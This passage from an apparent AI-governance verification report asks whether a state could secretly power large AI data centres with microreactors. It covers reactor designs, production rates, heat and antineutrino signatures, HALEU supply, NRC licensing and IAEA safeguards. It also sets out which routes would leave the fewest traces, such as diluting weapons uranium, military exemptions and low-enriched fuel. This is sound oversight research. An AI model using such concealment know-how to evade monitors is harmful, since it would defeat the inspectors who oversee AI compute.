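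## Microreactors: how many, how soon and what they show

A nuclear reactor burns nothing and runs in any weather, so it doesn't need a solar field's batteries or a wind farm's extra capacity. Conventional reactors are huge and take many years to build, but several American companies want to build much smaller ones in factories and deliver them by truck. Supplying a gigawatt would take from 40 to more than 1,000 of these microreactors, and by late 2026 none of the companies had delivered one to a customer.

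### How a microreactor works

When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it can split, releasing heat and two or three new neutrons. If one of those neutrons, on average, splits another nucleus, the chain reaction sustains itself and the reactor is "critical". Rods or drums that absorb neutrons control the rate. A coolant carries the heat from the core to machinery that turns part of it into electricity.

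A microreactor is built in a factory and produces roughly 1 to 20 MW of electricity. Small modular reactors are also built in factories, but they are larger, and crews combine them into a plant on site. NuScale Power (2026) lists 77 MW per module and up to 12 modules per plant. A conventional reactor produces about 1,000 MW and is built mostly on site. The United States has switched on only three conventional reactors since 2000, totalling 3.4 GW, according to NPR's *A startup wants to build a massive nuclear-powered data center* (2026).

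Kaleidos, from the Californian company Radiant, comes closest to a nuclear generator in a box. NEI Magazine reports that it makes 1 MW of electricity from 3 MW of heat, weighs 70 tonnes and fits in one shipping container. Helium flows through graphite blocks that hold TRISO fuel, uranium kernels coated in layers of carbon and ceramic. The uranium is HALEU, enriched to 5–20 per cent uranium-235, while most power reactors use fuel enriched to less than 5 per cent.

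Antares' R1 reactor needs no pumps to cool its core. According to New Atlas' *Modular next-gen US nuclear reactor goes critical* (2026), the core's heat boils sodium in sealed steel tubes, the vapour condenses at the cool end, and a wick draws the liquid back. Last Energy has shrunk the pressurised-water reactor, the most common type in the world. Its version runs on conventional low-enriched uranium, according to Freedom Bunker's *Microreactors Rack Up Wins With Grid-Scale Plants Stuck At Planning Meetings* (2026). Valar Atomics plans a helium-cooled unit of 25 MW, slightly above the usual limit for a microreactor.

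| Design | Electric output, MW | Coolant | Fuel | Time between refuellings | Units for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiant Kaleidos | 1 | Helium | HALEU, TRISO | up to 5 years | 1,000 |
| Antares R1 | 0.1–1 | Sodium heat pipes | HALEU, TRISO | not given | 1,000–10,000 |
| Last Energy | 20 | Pressurised water | Low-enriched uranium | not given | 50 |
| Valar Atomics | 25 | Helium | TRISO | not given | 40 |

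### Spares and factories

These counts assume that every reactor works all the time. If each one instead works 95 per cent of the time and they fail independently, it would take about 1,070 Kaleidos units to keep at least 1,000 running in 99 per cent of hours. It would take 57 of the 20 MW reactors to keep at least 50 running equally reliably. The larger reactors need about twice the proportion of spares because each failure removes a fiftieth of the required supply instead of a thousandth.

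Refuelling would increase the number of reactors needed. Radiant says it will take each Kaleidos back to its own site to refuel it. With refuelling every five years, about 214 of the 1,070 would leave each year. If each was away for six months, the operator would need another 107 to fill the gaps, or almost 1,180 in all. An operator who wanted only a year or two of training would not need the extra units, because new reactors arrive with enough fuel for longer than that.

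No factory can yet produce such numbers. Radiant's *Construction on new R-50 factory to begin in early 2026* (2025) projects a first unit in 2028 from a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and 50 a year "within a few years". But Nuclear News' *Radiant to build first microreactor at Tenn. Manhattan Project site* (2025) quotes the company's founder as expecting "over a dozen per year" in that time and describes 50 as the long-term goal.

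A factory making 50 reactors a year would take 21 years to build 1,070. Radiant designs each one to last 20 years, so the first would wear out before the last arrived. The factory could never sustain much more than a gigawatt of capacity, even with no other customers.

Radiant has since raised its ambitions, predicting in November 2026 that Oak Ridge would produce hundreds of units a year at full operation, according to TecnoAndroid's *Radiant Kaleidos, il microreattore su camion previsto dal 2028*. At 300 a year, building the fleet would take three and a half years. But World Nuclear News' *Radiant expands facilities to support microreactor deployment* (2026) reports that the company will now assemble its first commercial units in California while it continues to develop the Oak Ridge site, which still lacks a licence to receive fuel.

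Early units will also be expensive. Dir.bg's *САЩ подготвят масово производство на преносими ядрени микрореактори* reports that the US Army has set aside up to $750 million for 15 Kaleidos reactors, or up to $50 million each. At $50 million each, a thousand would cost $50 billion, about eight times the cost of the Abu Dhabi solar project. The army's money also pays for development, so later units should cost less. Even at a fifth of the price, a thousand would cost $10 billion.

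### What had run by late 2026

Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go*, a news roundup from 22 November 2026, counts seven new American reactor designs that reached criticality that year.

| Reactor | Developer | First critical, 2026 | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZiaCore | Los Alamos National Laboratory | April–May | Nevada |
| Mark-0 | Antares | 4 June | Idaho |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | 18 June | Utah |
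| Unity | Deployable Energy | 30 June | Idaho |
| Aalo-X test reactor | Aalo Atomics | 4 July | Idaho |
| Groves-1 | Oklo | 5 August | Texas |
| eVinci, one-fifth scale | Westinghouse | 24 August | Nevada |

These were physics tests that released very little heat. After the Antares test, the director of Idaho National Laboratory said that zero-power criticality "is not electricity generation" (POWER Magazine, *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality*, 2026). Oklo (2026) uses Groves-1, which is not meant to generate power, for isotope research, equipment tests and staff training.

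Only Valar went on to generate electricity. On 1 July it powered a single Nvidia chip from its Ward 250 reactor. It used a thermoelectric device, which turns a temperature difference directly into current. Inc. Russia puts the output at 10 kW, and a gigawatt is 100,000 times as much. The demonstration also had no turbine, which a commercial plant would need.

Longer runs should follow in 2027. Antares plans to run its next reactor, Mark-1, at full electrical power for six months, though the Department of Energy was still reviewing the design in October (Patel, 2026, *Antares Secures BWXT Fuel Agreement, Advances DOE Review for Electricity-Producing Mark-1*). In late November, Radiant's Kaleidos reactor was in an Idaho test hall, partway through the final review it must pass before fuelling. Radiant wants to run it for the equivalent of 60 days at full power. Last Energy had also reached its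 final review, and Idaho National Laboratory expected its own MARVEL microreactor to go critical in December.

The contracts are even further from delivered power. Equinix, which runs data centres, has signed an agreement with Radiant for 20 Kaleidos units, the closest any data-centre company has come to a firm order for microreactors. The units would supply 2 per cent of a gigawatt, and the reactor has not yet started up. Valar and Nvidia plan a 30 MW AI site in Utah, but KSL's *New partnership touts nuclear-powered AI with minimal water use* (2026) describes their deal as a collaboration "to explore" such projects. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have made bigger nuclear commitments, but these involve small modular reactors or the restart of an old plant.

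Valar has also asked to use federal land in Utah for Project Beehive, a campus of data centres with 456 reactors. NPR reports a planned output of 9.6 GW, with the first reactors due to start in 2028 and completion planned for 2032. TechRadar's *Utah could get a 9.6GW nuclear data center campus with Project Beehive* points out that 456 units of 25 MW would produce 11.4 GW. Valar has not explained the difference. The extra capacity could be a reserve, since 384 reactors would produce 9.6 GW, leaving 72 spare, or the plant may use some of the power itself.

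To finish by the end of 2032, Valar would have to install a reactor every four days for five years. But its chief executive, Isaiah Taylor, wants to go from one reactor a year to one every six months, then one a month, "and then even faster" (Wade and Ludlow, 2026, *El Segundo nuclear startup raises $1 billion*).

### Land, fences and heavy trucks

Project Beehive would occupy about 9,650 acres (39 square kilometres) of federal and state land, including the data centres, a fuel factory and waste stores. That is 4 square kilometres per gigawatt, compared with 90 to 150 square kilometres per gigawatt for a solar field alone.

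A Kaleidos fleet could be even more compact. If each unit and its cooling equipment took up 1,000 square metres, a thousand of them would cover one square kilometre, or 10,000 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image. The fleet would be easy to see but hard to identify, because rows of identical containers could also be batteries, which a data centre has good reason to own. Radiant's site might look different from a battery site in high-resolution commercial images, because the reactors need shielding and large fans.

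A nuclear operator would normally put guards, barriers and at least one strong fence around the reactors. These show up well in half-metre images, but military bases and many data centres have them too. *U.S. Army Mobilizes $2.2B Janus Program* (Patel, 2026) describes the army's five-year plan, worth up to $2.2 billion, to install more than 20 microreactors on its own land. A new fence on a base that already has a perimeter would be very weak evidence of a reactor.

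Deliveries would be more conspicuous. The first Kaleidos travelled more than 1,000 miles by trailer from California to Idaho, as World Nuclear News' *Kaleidos microreactor begins journey to Idaho* (2026) reports. The 70-tonne reactor alone weighs about twice the normal American limit for a loaded truck, so each trip needs a permit and a suitable route. A site receiving 1,070 units in 18 months would take about two such loads a day. Refuelling would later require about eight loads a week, counting both the reactors removed and their replacements. The military flew Ward 250 to Utah in a C-17 transport aircraft, but airlifting a whole fleet would be hard to hide.

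In the United States, an ordinary commercial project also appears in public records long before the first delivery. KSL's *Nuclear-powered AI data center proposed on state and federal land* reports that Utah's land board approved Valar's lease of state land on 17 September 2026. The federal land agency confirmed the larger application that month, and its review will include public comment. Reporters had described the site, its size and its purpose before construction was due to begin, but a secret government project would skip the lease approval and public comment.

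### Reactor heat

A Kaleidos releases 2 MW of waste heat for every megawatt of electricity. By NuScale's figures, its reactor produces 250 MW of heat to generate 77 MW of electricity, which is a slightly worse ratio. A gigawatt of microreactors would therefore release about 2 GW of waste heat, a third more than the 1.5 GW from gas engines, in addition to the heat from the computers.

Kaleidos uses fans and doesn't need a dedicated water supply, according to Generation Atomic's *Radiant Nuclear The Advanced Reactor Race Goes Tiny & Truckable*. If the air warms by 20 degrees on its way through the coolers, carrying off 2 GW takes

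2,000,000 ÷ (1.0 × 20) = 100,000 kg of air per second

where 1.0 is the heat, in kilojoules, that warms a kilogram of air by one degree. That is about 83,000 cubic metres a second. At a speed of 3 metres per second, it needs 28,000 square metres of openings, the area of four football pitches. Hotter exhaust air would allow smaller coolers, but they would then stand out more clearly in infrared images.

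Spread over a site of one square kilometre, 2 GW of heat is 2,000 watts per square metre, twice the power of full sunlight, and it continues all night. The thermal sensors on the newest Landsat satellites have pixels 100 metres wide, so the site would fill about a hundred of them. Much of the heat would leave as warm air, which these sensors hardly detect, so an analyst would mainly see the warm metal of the coolers. None of the new designs has run at full power yet, so nobody knows how bright a fleet would look.

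Buried reactors would still leave this trace. The company Deep Fission wants to lower pressurised-water reactors a mile underground, though its prototype canister has gone down only 100 feet. Even at full depth, the heat would have to come up to drive a turbine, and the waste heat would have to leave at the surface or through groundwater.

Heat also helps to identify the power source. If a site constantly gives off gigawatts of heat but has no exhaust, gas pipeline or large power line, there are few explanations other than a reactor.

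### Antineutrinos and radioactive gases

The fragments of split uranium emit antineutrinos, particles that can pass through the whole Earth. *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (2009) notes that shielding does not affect the signal, so an operator could not block it by burying the reactor. But the particles are hard to detect because they pass through detectors just as easily.

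A typical detector is a tank of scintillator, a liquid that flashes when an antineutrino hits a hydrogen nucleus. *Nuclear Reactor Safeguards and Monitoring with Antineutrino Detectors* considers one tonne of it 24 metres from a conventional core that produces 3.4 GW of heat. The known reaction rate gives about 5,000 events a day there. Since the signal falls with the square of the distance, the number of events a day is roughly

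N = 0.9 × M × P ÷ d²

where M is the detector's mass in tonnes, P the reactor's heat in gigawatts and d the distance in kilometres. Beyond about 100 kilometres, roughly half of the antineutrinos have changed into types that the detector misses, and the last two rows below allow for this.

| Source | Distance | Detector, tonnes | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Kaleidos, 3 MW of heat | 24 m | 1 | 5 a day |
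| 1 GW fleet, 3 GW of heat | 1 km | 10 | 27 a day |
| 1 GW fleet | 10 km | 1,000 | 27 a day |
| 1 GW fleet | 100 km | 20,000 | about 3 a day |
| 1 GW fleet | 1,000 km | 20,000 | about 10 a year |

The 20,000-tonne detector is the size of JUNO in southern China, which took about a decade to build. Other reactors would also interfere. Power plants producing 100 GW of heat 1,000 kilometres away would cause about a third as many events as a hidden fleet 100 kilometres away. An inspectorate therefore couldn't search a large country this way, though a giant detector near a border might confirm a suspicion about one site.

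Antineutrinos are much more useful at a declared plant, where a detector within a kilometre could check whether the fleet was running at its stated power. Houston, Bogetic and colleagues (2023), in *A Neutrino Detector Design for Safeguarding Small Modular Reactors*, studied how small and how shallow such a detector could be. A deeper detector records fewer false signals because rock blocks the cosmic rays that cause them. A single Kaleidos would be hard to detect even from right beside it, because five events a day could easily be lost among those false signals.

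Radioactive gases are a weaker sign of a microreactor. Fission produces xenon and krypton, and the worldwide network that monitors for nuclear tests can detect tiny amounts of radioactive xenon. But TRISO coatings are designed to trap these gases, the reactor vessel is a further barrier, and Radiant would open its units at its own plant. A distant station probably would not detect gas from a healthy reactor, though a damaged one could release enough. Neutrons that leak from a core also turn some of the argon in the surrounding air into argon-41. Half of it decays in under two hours, so any search would have to be within some tens of kilometres downwind, and good shielding would leave very little to find. Gamma rays and neutrons fade within a few hundred metres of air.

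### A small site and a long production run

Judging by physical appearance alone, microreactors are easier to hide than solar or wind power. They need only 1–5% of the land a solar field does, and they work as well in a cloudy industrial region as in an open desert. They would also arrive with their fuel inside, whereas a gigawatt of diesel engines would need about 310,000 tanker loads over five years.

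Each microreactor produces only 1 MW, though, so an operator needs more than a thousand. Making them would take a factory years, and suppliers would have to provide a reactor vessel, graphite core and generating machinery for each one. Even if Radiant reached 300 units a year in 2030 and sold them all to one buyer, the fleet would not be complete until 2033. An order of that size would take up a new industry's entire output, so other customers would notice delays to their own orders even if they never learned the reason.

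A state that builds nuclear submarines or aircraft carriers already makes compact reactors, so it doesn't have to wait for start-ups to develop them. Scher and Thiergart's figure for carriers suggests that the reactors of perhaps five to ten ships could supply a gigawatt. But navies order only a few reactors a year, so diverting them to data centres would delay vessels that foreign intelligence services already count.

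The argument from numbers is much weaker for reactors of 20 or 25 MW. Building 57 of them would take almost five years at one a month, but less than eight months at the pace Valar needs for Project Beehive. At that pace, a hidden order might be mistaken for an ordinary customer's. The amount of uranium needed is harder to reduce, because it depends mainly on how much energy the fleet produces and very little on the number of reactors.

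## Reactor fuel: licences, accounting and inspection

Only a few plants in the world can make fuel for microreactors, and in most countries international inspectors check the records of it. A gigawatt of microreactors would need more than a hundred times as much high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) as American centrifuges have made in recent years. These limits mainly affect countries that have to buy their fuel. Russia and China can enrich uranium themselves, and neither has to open most of its nuclear plants to inspectors.

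### From ore to reactor core

Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. A conversion plant turns uranium ore concentrate into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when gently heated. An enrichment plant spins the gas in a cascade of linked centrifuges, each of which slightly raises the share of uranium-235. A fabrication plant makes the enriched uranium into solid fuel, and trucks carry it to the reactor.

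Small cores usually need HALEU instead of ordinary reactor fuel because they have more surface for their volume, so more neutrons escape before they can split another nucleus. TRISO particles also leave less room for uranium, because carbon and ceramic take up much of the space. HALEU compensates for both problems and lets a sealed core run for years, which is why Radiant's Kaleidos and Antares' R1 use it. The pressurised-water designs from Last Energy and Deep Fission do not use it.

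TRISO fuel is also harder to make than ordinary fuel pellets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Environmental Impact Statement for the TRISO-X Special Nuclear Material License Application* (2026) describes the process that TRISO-X, a subsidiary of the reactor company X-energy, plans to use at its plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Workers will dissolve uranium oxide powder in nitric acid, turn droplets of the solution into gel spheres and heat these into hard kernels. They will then coat the kernels, press them with graphite powder and bake the result into balls or cylinders.

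### How much uranium a gigawatt needs

Burn-up is the energy that a tonne of uranium releases before it leaves the reactor, measured in gigawatt-days of heat. A core that produces P gigawatts of heat for T days at a burn-up of B needs

M = P × T ÷ B

tonnes of uranium. A Kaleidos produces 3 MW of heat for up to five years, which is 5.5 gigawatt-days.

X-energy's larger Xe-100 reactor gives an upper limit for the burn-up. The Department of Energy's *TRISO-X Receives NRC Special Nuclear Material License for Advanced Fuel Fabrication Facility* (2026) reports that the first building in Oak Ridge, TX-1, can make 700,000 fuel balls a year, enough for 11 reactors of 200 MW of heat each. Each ball holds about 7 grams of uranium, so a year's production contains about 4.9 tonnes. Running at full power all year, the 11 reactors would produce about 800 gigawatt-days of heat from that uranium, a burn-up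 of about 164 gigawatt-days per tonne.

The Xe-100 can reach that figure because it takes in fresh fuel while it runs, which a sealed core like the Kaleidos's can't do. At a burn-up of 160, a Kaleidos would start with 34 kg of HALEU containing less than 7 kg of uranium-235. It would have to split almost 6 kg of uranium in five years, leaving too little to keep the chain reaction going. A burn-up of 40 is more plausible, though the true value could be half or twice that.

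| Burn-up, gigawatt-days per tonne | HALEU per Kaleidos, kg | First cores for 1,070 units, tonnes | Yearly use at 1 GW, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 274 | 293 | 55 |
| 40 | 137 | 146 | 27 |
| 80 | 68 | 73 | 14 |

Running the reactors only for a 90-day training run would save little uranium. Each core needs enough uranium-235 to sustain a chain reaction from its first day, so the operator would have to load most of the 146 tonnes before the computers started.

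Enrichers measure their effort in separative work units (SWU). Making a kilogram of HALEU enriched to 19.75 per cent takes about 42 kg of natural uranium and 41 SWU if the waste contains 0.25 per cent uranium-235. The first cores would therefore take about 6,200 tonnes of natural uranium and 6 million SWU, roughly a tenth of the world's annual enrichment capacity.

Small pressurised-water reactors need a similar weight of uranium but much less enrichment. If they are as efficient as NuScale's and reach a burn-up of 30 gigawatt-days per tonne, a gigawatt of capacity would use about 40 tonnes a year. The first cores for 57 reactors would hold about 180 tonnes if each core lasted four years. The world's power reactors take in roughly 7,000 tonnes of fuel a year, so a buyer could find 180 tonnes on the ordinary market.

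### Where the HALEU could come from

The only American plant making HALEU is a cascade of 16 centrifuges in Piketon, Ohio. Centrus Energy's *Centrus Signs Contract with Department of Energy for $900 Million Award* (2026) puts the plant's total output by mid-2026 at just over 1,900 kg. About a third of that weight is fluorine, so it contains about 1,300 kg of uranium. Power Magazine's *Centrus Signs $900M DOE Contract* puts the production rate at 900 kg a year, which contains about 600 kg of uranium.

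Centrus plans to make 12 tonnes a year and expects its first new capacity by 2029. The first new centrifuge left its factory in October 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Centrus ships first centrifuge for Piketon plant expansion* (2026). Antares signed a contract with Centrus in September, and World Nuclear News' *Antares, Centrus sign multi-year HALEU contract* (2026) reports that deliveries will start by the end of the decade.

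Developers meanwhile depend on government stocks. Congress told the US Department of Energy to try to release 3 tonnes by September 2024, 8 more by the end of 2025 and another 10 by June 2026, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *US Department of Energy makes additional HALEU commitments* (2025). A presidential order of May 2025 also called for a fuel bank of at least 20 tonnes for private reactors on the department's sites, which may overlap with the amounts Congress set.

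The material comes from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which manages American weapons uranium, and from other Department of Energy reserves. Utility Dive reports that ten applicants received no allocation in the first round. By August 2025 the department had conditionally promised material to eight companies. The department's *Energy Department to Distribute Third Round of HALEU to NASA and Radiant* (2026) reports that it added NASA as a recipient and gave Radiant a second allocation, for a reactor at a Space Force base in Colorado.

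The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA)'s *U.S. Secures Largest-Ever HALEU Shipment to Power American Nuclear Industry* (May 2026) announced the arrival of 1.7 tonnes of HALEU from Japan. The uranium had fuelled the Fast Critical Assembly, a research reactor that Japan has shut down. The Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee must process it before companies can use it. It was the NNSA's largest international shipment of uranium ever, but it would fuel only 12 Kaleidos reactors.

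| Source | HALEU, tonnes of uranium | Kaleidos cores at a burn-up of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Piketon, one year at the 2026 rate | 0.6 | 4 |
| Piketon, everything made by mid-2026 | 1.3 | 9 |
| Shipment from Japan | 1.7 | 12 |
| Centrus's planned yearly output | 12 | 88 |
| Releases sought by Congress | 21 | 153 |
| First cores for a gigawatt fleet | 146 | 1,070 |

Even at 12 tonnes a year, Centrus would take 12 years to enrich the first cores if it had no other customers. Money is a smaller obstacle. The department's contract includes an option to buy HALEU at $17 million a tonne, and at that price the first cores would cost about $2.5 billion before fabrication. Power Magazine identifies TENEX, part of Russia's state nuclear company Rosatom, as the only commercial supplier, and cites the World Nuclear Association as saying that China also has the infrastructure to make HALEU at scale. An outside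 buyer would therefore need the consent of one of very few governments.

### American licences and accounts

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees civilian nuclear plants in the United States. Under its regulation 10 CFR Part 70, a company needs an NRC licence to hold enriched uranium, whether for enrichment, fabrication or storage. The rules become stricter as the uranium becomes more useful for weapons. Ten kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent puts a site in Category II, and one Kaleidos core holds 27 kg. The owner must then keep the uranium in a controlled area with intrusion alarms, vet the staff and search vehicles as they leave. Ordinary low-enriched fuel falls in the less demanding Category III.

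Every licensee with this much uranium also has to keep accounts. When a plant takes stock, its staff compare what they measure with what the books predict:

missing = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is rarely zero, because scales have errors and powder sticks to pipes. A Category II plant must take stock at least every nine months. The sender and receiver of each shipment file separate reports to a national database, so a false figure from one of them would show up as a mismatch.

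The accepted measurement error for a uranium fuel plant is about 0.3 per cent of the material it handles. For a plant that processes 25 tonnes a year, that is about 75 kg, or roughly half a Kaleidos core. Someone might be able to hide the theft of one core within that error, but not the theft of a thousand cores.

#### Fuel plants on the public record

TRISO-X applied for its Part 70 licence in 2022 and received it on 13 February 2026. The licence runs for 40 years and is the first for a Category II fuel plant. It is also among the first licences for new fuel facilities in over half a century, according to *NRC approves first-ever advanced reactor fuel factory* (Camacho, 2026). The company can't bring in HALEU until NRC inspectors have checked the equipment, procedures and staff training, according to *NRC grants license for TRISO-X fuel manufacturing using HALEU* (American Nuclear Society,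 2026). Production should begin in early 2028.

The environmental statement shows how much a civilian licence makes public. It gives the plant's latitude and longitude, expected water use, maximum workforce of 1,569 and the status of its city permits. It also forecasts yearly truck traffic: 36 loads of uranium arriving, 196 loads of finished fuel leaving and 60 loads of radioactive waste. The two planned buildings are to process 25 tonnes of uranium a year, so the average load of fuel would contain 128 kg, about as much as one Kaleidos core. At full capacity, the buildings would need almost six years to make the first cores for a gigawatt of reactors, and TX-1 alone would need 30 years.

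Radiant's reactor factory in Oak Ridge is at an earlier stage. The company applied for a licence in February 2026, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal of eight months for the review in its *NRC Launches Accelerated Review of Radiant’s Application for Special Nuclear Material License* (2026). The American Nuclear Society's *NRC to review Radiant R-50 Part 70 license application* (2026) gives a target date of 18 December and a typical review time of 18 months. On 23 November the regulator found that the project would have no significant environmental impact, but it had not yet granted the licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

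That licence would let Radiant receive and store TRISO fuel and load it into graphite blocks. The company will need separate permission to fuel or test complete reactors in Oak Ridge. Even this limited review has produced detailed public records. In a letter about historic buildings, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission identified the site as the former K-27 and K-29 buildings of the wartime enrichment complex, gave its size as about 30 acres and said where to find the application.

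Enrichment plants leave similar records. On 30 November the NRC licensed Global Laser Enrichment's $1.76 billion plant in Kentucky, after publishing its safety and environmental reports. WKMS's *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah* (2026) reports that residents and an environmental group had sued over the review, but a court dismissed the case. The Vanguard USA's *NRC review backs license for GLE Paducah laser enrichment* (2026) gives the plant's enrichment limit as 8 per cent uranium-235, too low for most microreactors, so the plant will not solve the HALEU shortage.

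Transport is less open. The NRC publishes its approvals of shipping containers, but the notice that a sender of Category II uranium must give it before each trip is confidential. Containers for HALEU are also scarce, because the fuel could undergo a chain reaction in a package that is safe for ordinary fuel. The American Nuclear Society's *Five companies receive DOE awards for HALEU transport packages* (2025) reports $11 million in grants to develop better containers. The Japanese shipment involved agencies in Japan and the United States, the British carrier Nuclear Transport Solutions and Britain's nuclear police. The NNSA announced it only once it was complete.

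### Faster licences and military exemptions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is trying to license microreactors more quickly. Its proposed Part 57, announced on 24 April 2026, would allow a company to seek approval for a fleet of identical reactors. *NRC proposed rule aims for speedier microreactor licensing* (Acharya, 2026) gives a target of six months to a year for an operating licence. The public could comment until 15 June, and the rule was still a proposal in October.

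To qualify, a company would have to show that even a severe accident would expose someone at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem of radiation, about three years of natural background. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* also describes a limit of 10 tonnes of nuclear fuel per reactor. A Kaleidos at a burn-up of 40 would hold just over 1 per cent of that.

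Part 57 would reduce some of these traces. A company that also had Part 70 permission could fuel a reactor at the factory and deliver it ready to run, so no separate fuel shipments would go to the data centre. In *NRC Part 57*, the newsletter writer genathekernel adds that one operator could run a fleet remotely, and that a reactor on old industrial land could skip an environmental impact statement if it used no surface water or groundwater for cooling. An air-cooled Kaleidos beside a data centre might meet those conditions. The company would still need a licence, and an ordinary licensing process would create public documents.

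Some reactors need no NRC licence because the Department of Energy can authorise test reactors itself, and it authorised most of those that went critical in 2026. Perkins Coie's *NRC Proposes Accelerated Licensing Pathway for DOE and DOW Authorized Reactor Designs* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that in 2025 the department offered four of its sites to developers of AI data centres and said it preferred innovative power sources, including nuclear. A large AI site on federal land could therefore start with reactors that the department had approved. The department publishes some records. Its short environmental notice *CX-034197* (2025), for example, gives the heat output, coolant and fuel of the Kaleidos reactor.

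Under section 91(b) of the Atomic Energy Act, the military can also authorise reactors for its own use. The army is doing this openly in its Janus programme, but the military could keep approvals for a classified project secret. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies reuse data from energy-department and military reactors when they apply for commercial licences. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports that critics told the NRC that classified data could weaken civilian oversight. The NRC replied that it would still review each application independently.

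| Stage | American licence or record | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment and fabrication | Part 70 licence | Applications and reviews, without security details |
| Transport | Container approval and advance notice | Container approvals, but not the notices |
| Commercial reactor | Licence under Part 50, 52 or 53 | Applications and reviews |
| Commercial microreactor, if Part 57 passes | Faster licence, possibly for a fleet | Applications, sometimes without an environmental review |
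| Energy-department reactor | Department authorisation | Announcements and some environmental records |
| Military reactor | Section 91(b) authorisation | Whatever the military releases |
| All civilian stages | Stock and transfer reports | Almost nothing about individual sites |

### International safeguards

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Every other member must accept comprehensive safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks all nuclear material in peaceful use. The government has to declare each nuclear plant's location, purpose and capacity, normally as soon as it decides to build. It also reports changes in its uranium stocks. Inspectors compare these reports with their own measurements, seal containers and install cameras.

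The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb after further processing. For uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, this is 75 kg of uranium-235. Three Kaleidos cores would contain slightly more, and the first cores for a gigawatt fleet would contain almost 400 times as much. A government must also report an export of uranium in advance if the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment is above one. For a Kaleidos core this comes to

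137 × 0.1975² = 5.3

so even a single core would count.

The Additional Protocol, in force in more than 140 states, helps inspectors look for plants that a government has not declared, which they have much less power to do without it. The government has to describe its uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and trade in specialised nuclear equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often with a day's notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of enriched uranium.

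Governments have hidden nuclear facilities before, but much smaller ones than a gigawatt fleet would require. Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow, which Western leaders exposed in 2009, had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. Iran's centrifuges at the time each produced roughly 1 SWU a year, so the plant would have needed 2,000 years to enrich the fuel for the fleet's first cores.

A non-nuclear-weapon state would therefore struggle to fuel a gigawatt fleet of reactors in secret, but it could do so openly without mentioning AI. The IAEA checks that nobody diverts uranium to weapons. It has no mandate to ask which computers use a reactor's electricity, and it keeps most of what governments tell it confidential. An AI inspectorate would need a separate agreement to see governments' declarations, but it could then compare the reactors and their outputs with known electricity users.

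Comprehensive safeguards also have an exception for military reactors, provided the fuel is not used for weapons. Negotiators had submarines in mind, but a government could in principle claim the exception for reactors at a military data centre. It would have to tell the IAEA how much uranium it was withdrawing from safeguards and agree on arrangements for returning it. The request would attract attention because no state has yet completed this process.

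The five nuclear-weapon states are under much looser rules. Each offers the IAEA a list of civilian plants, and the agency inspects only a few of them. The United States offers nearly all its civilian plants, while Russia and China offer far fewer. The five states' additional protocols are also narrower, and China's mainly covers its nuclear dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states. The United States and China, which lead in AI, are therefore among the countries where international safeguards would reveal least.

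### States that enrich their own uranium

Russia has by far the largest enrichment industry, with a capacity of about 27 million SWU a year. Enriching the first cores over three years would take about 7 per cent of that capacity, and foreign customers would probably not notice. Russia already makes fuel enriched to just under 20 per cent for icebreakers and a floating power plant, so it has the equipment and an ordinary explanation for using it.

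Russia could also dilute old weapons uranium. Mixing a tonne of uranium enriched to 90 per cent with natural uranium yields about 4.7 tonnes of HALEU, so the first cores would take about 31 tonnes of weapons uranium. Outside estimates put Russia's stock at several hundred tonnes. Because no enrichment plant would have to run and no uranium would cross a border, a Russian fleet could get its enriched uranium without outsiders seeing anything unusual in trade or safeguards records.

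China has less enrichment capacity and weapons uranium to spare. It could enrich about 10 million SWU a year in the early 2020s, and its capacity has been growing. Supplying six million SWU over three years would use up to a fifth of the early-2020s capacity, while the country also needs fuel for dozens of new power reactors. China could build more centrifuges. Outside estimates put its stock of weapons uranium at only about 14 tonnes, which would be too little even if China gave up all of it. The 6,200 tonnes of natural uranium would be easier to supply, because China has imported and stockpiled far more.

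Fabrication would be a tighter limit than enrichment. China's TRISO plant at Baotou, which supplies a pebble-bed power station in Shandong, opened with a capacity of 300,000 fuel balls a year. At 7 grams of uranium each, that is 2.1 tonnes a year, so making 146 tonnes would take 70 years. To finish in three years, China would need more than 20 plants of that size or a few much larger ones. The uranium would be enriched enough to need strict limits on how much could be kept in one place, so the buildings would have to be bigger than the tonnage alone would require.

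Ordinary low-enriched fuel would avoid this bottleneck. China's existing reactors use more than 1,000 tonnes of it a year, so another 40 tonnes for small pressurised-water reactors would add less than 4 per cent. The first cores would be a larger order, but existing factories could spread the work over several years. If China or Russia chose this type of reactor, outsiders would get almost no warning from the fuel supply and would have to look for the reactors themselves.

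A HALEU fleet would leave more visible traces. Satellites can watch known enrichment and fuel sites for new halls, fences and car parks, though centrifuges use little power and give off little heat. Enriching the first cores would take only about 300 GWh of electricity, less than two weeks of the data centre's supply. Guarded trucks would carry fuel to the factory or the reactors, and highly radioactive used cores would later need shielded storage. Foreign intelligence services could also hear about the project from some of the thousands of people involved.

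None of this would show what the reactors were for. Analysts who found a new TRISO plant twenty times the size of the one at Baotou would conclude that China was preparing to run many high-temperature reactors, but China already says it wants these for electricity and industrial heat.

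## Fuel cells, hydrogen, geothermal and hydropower

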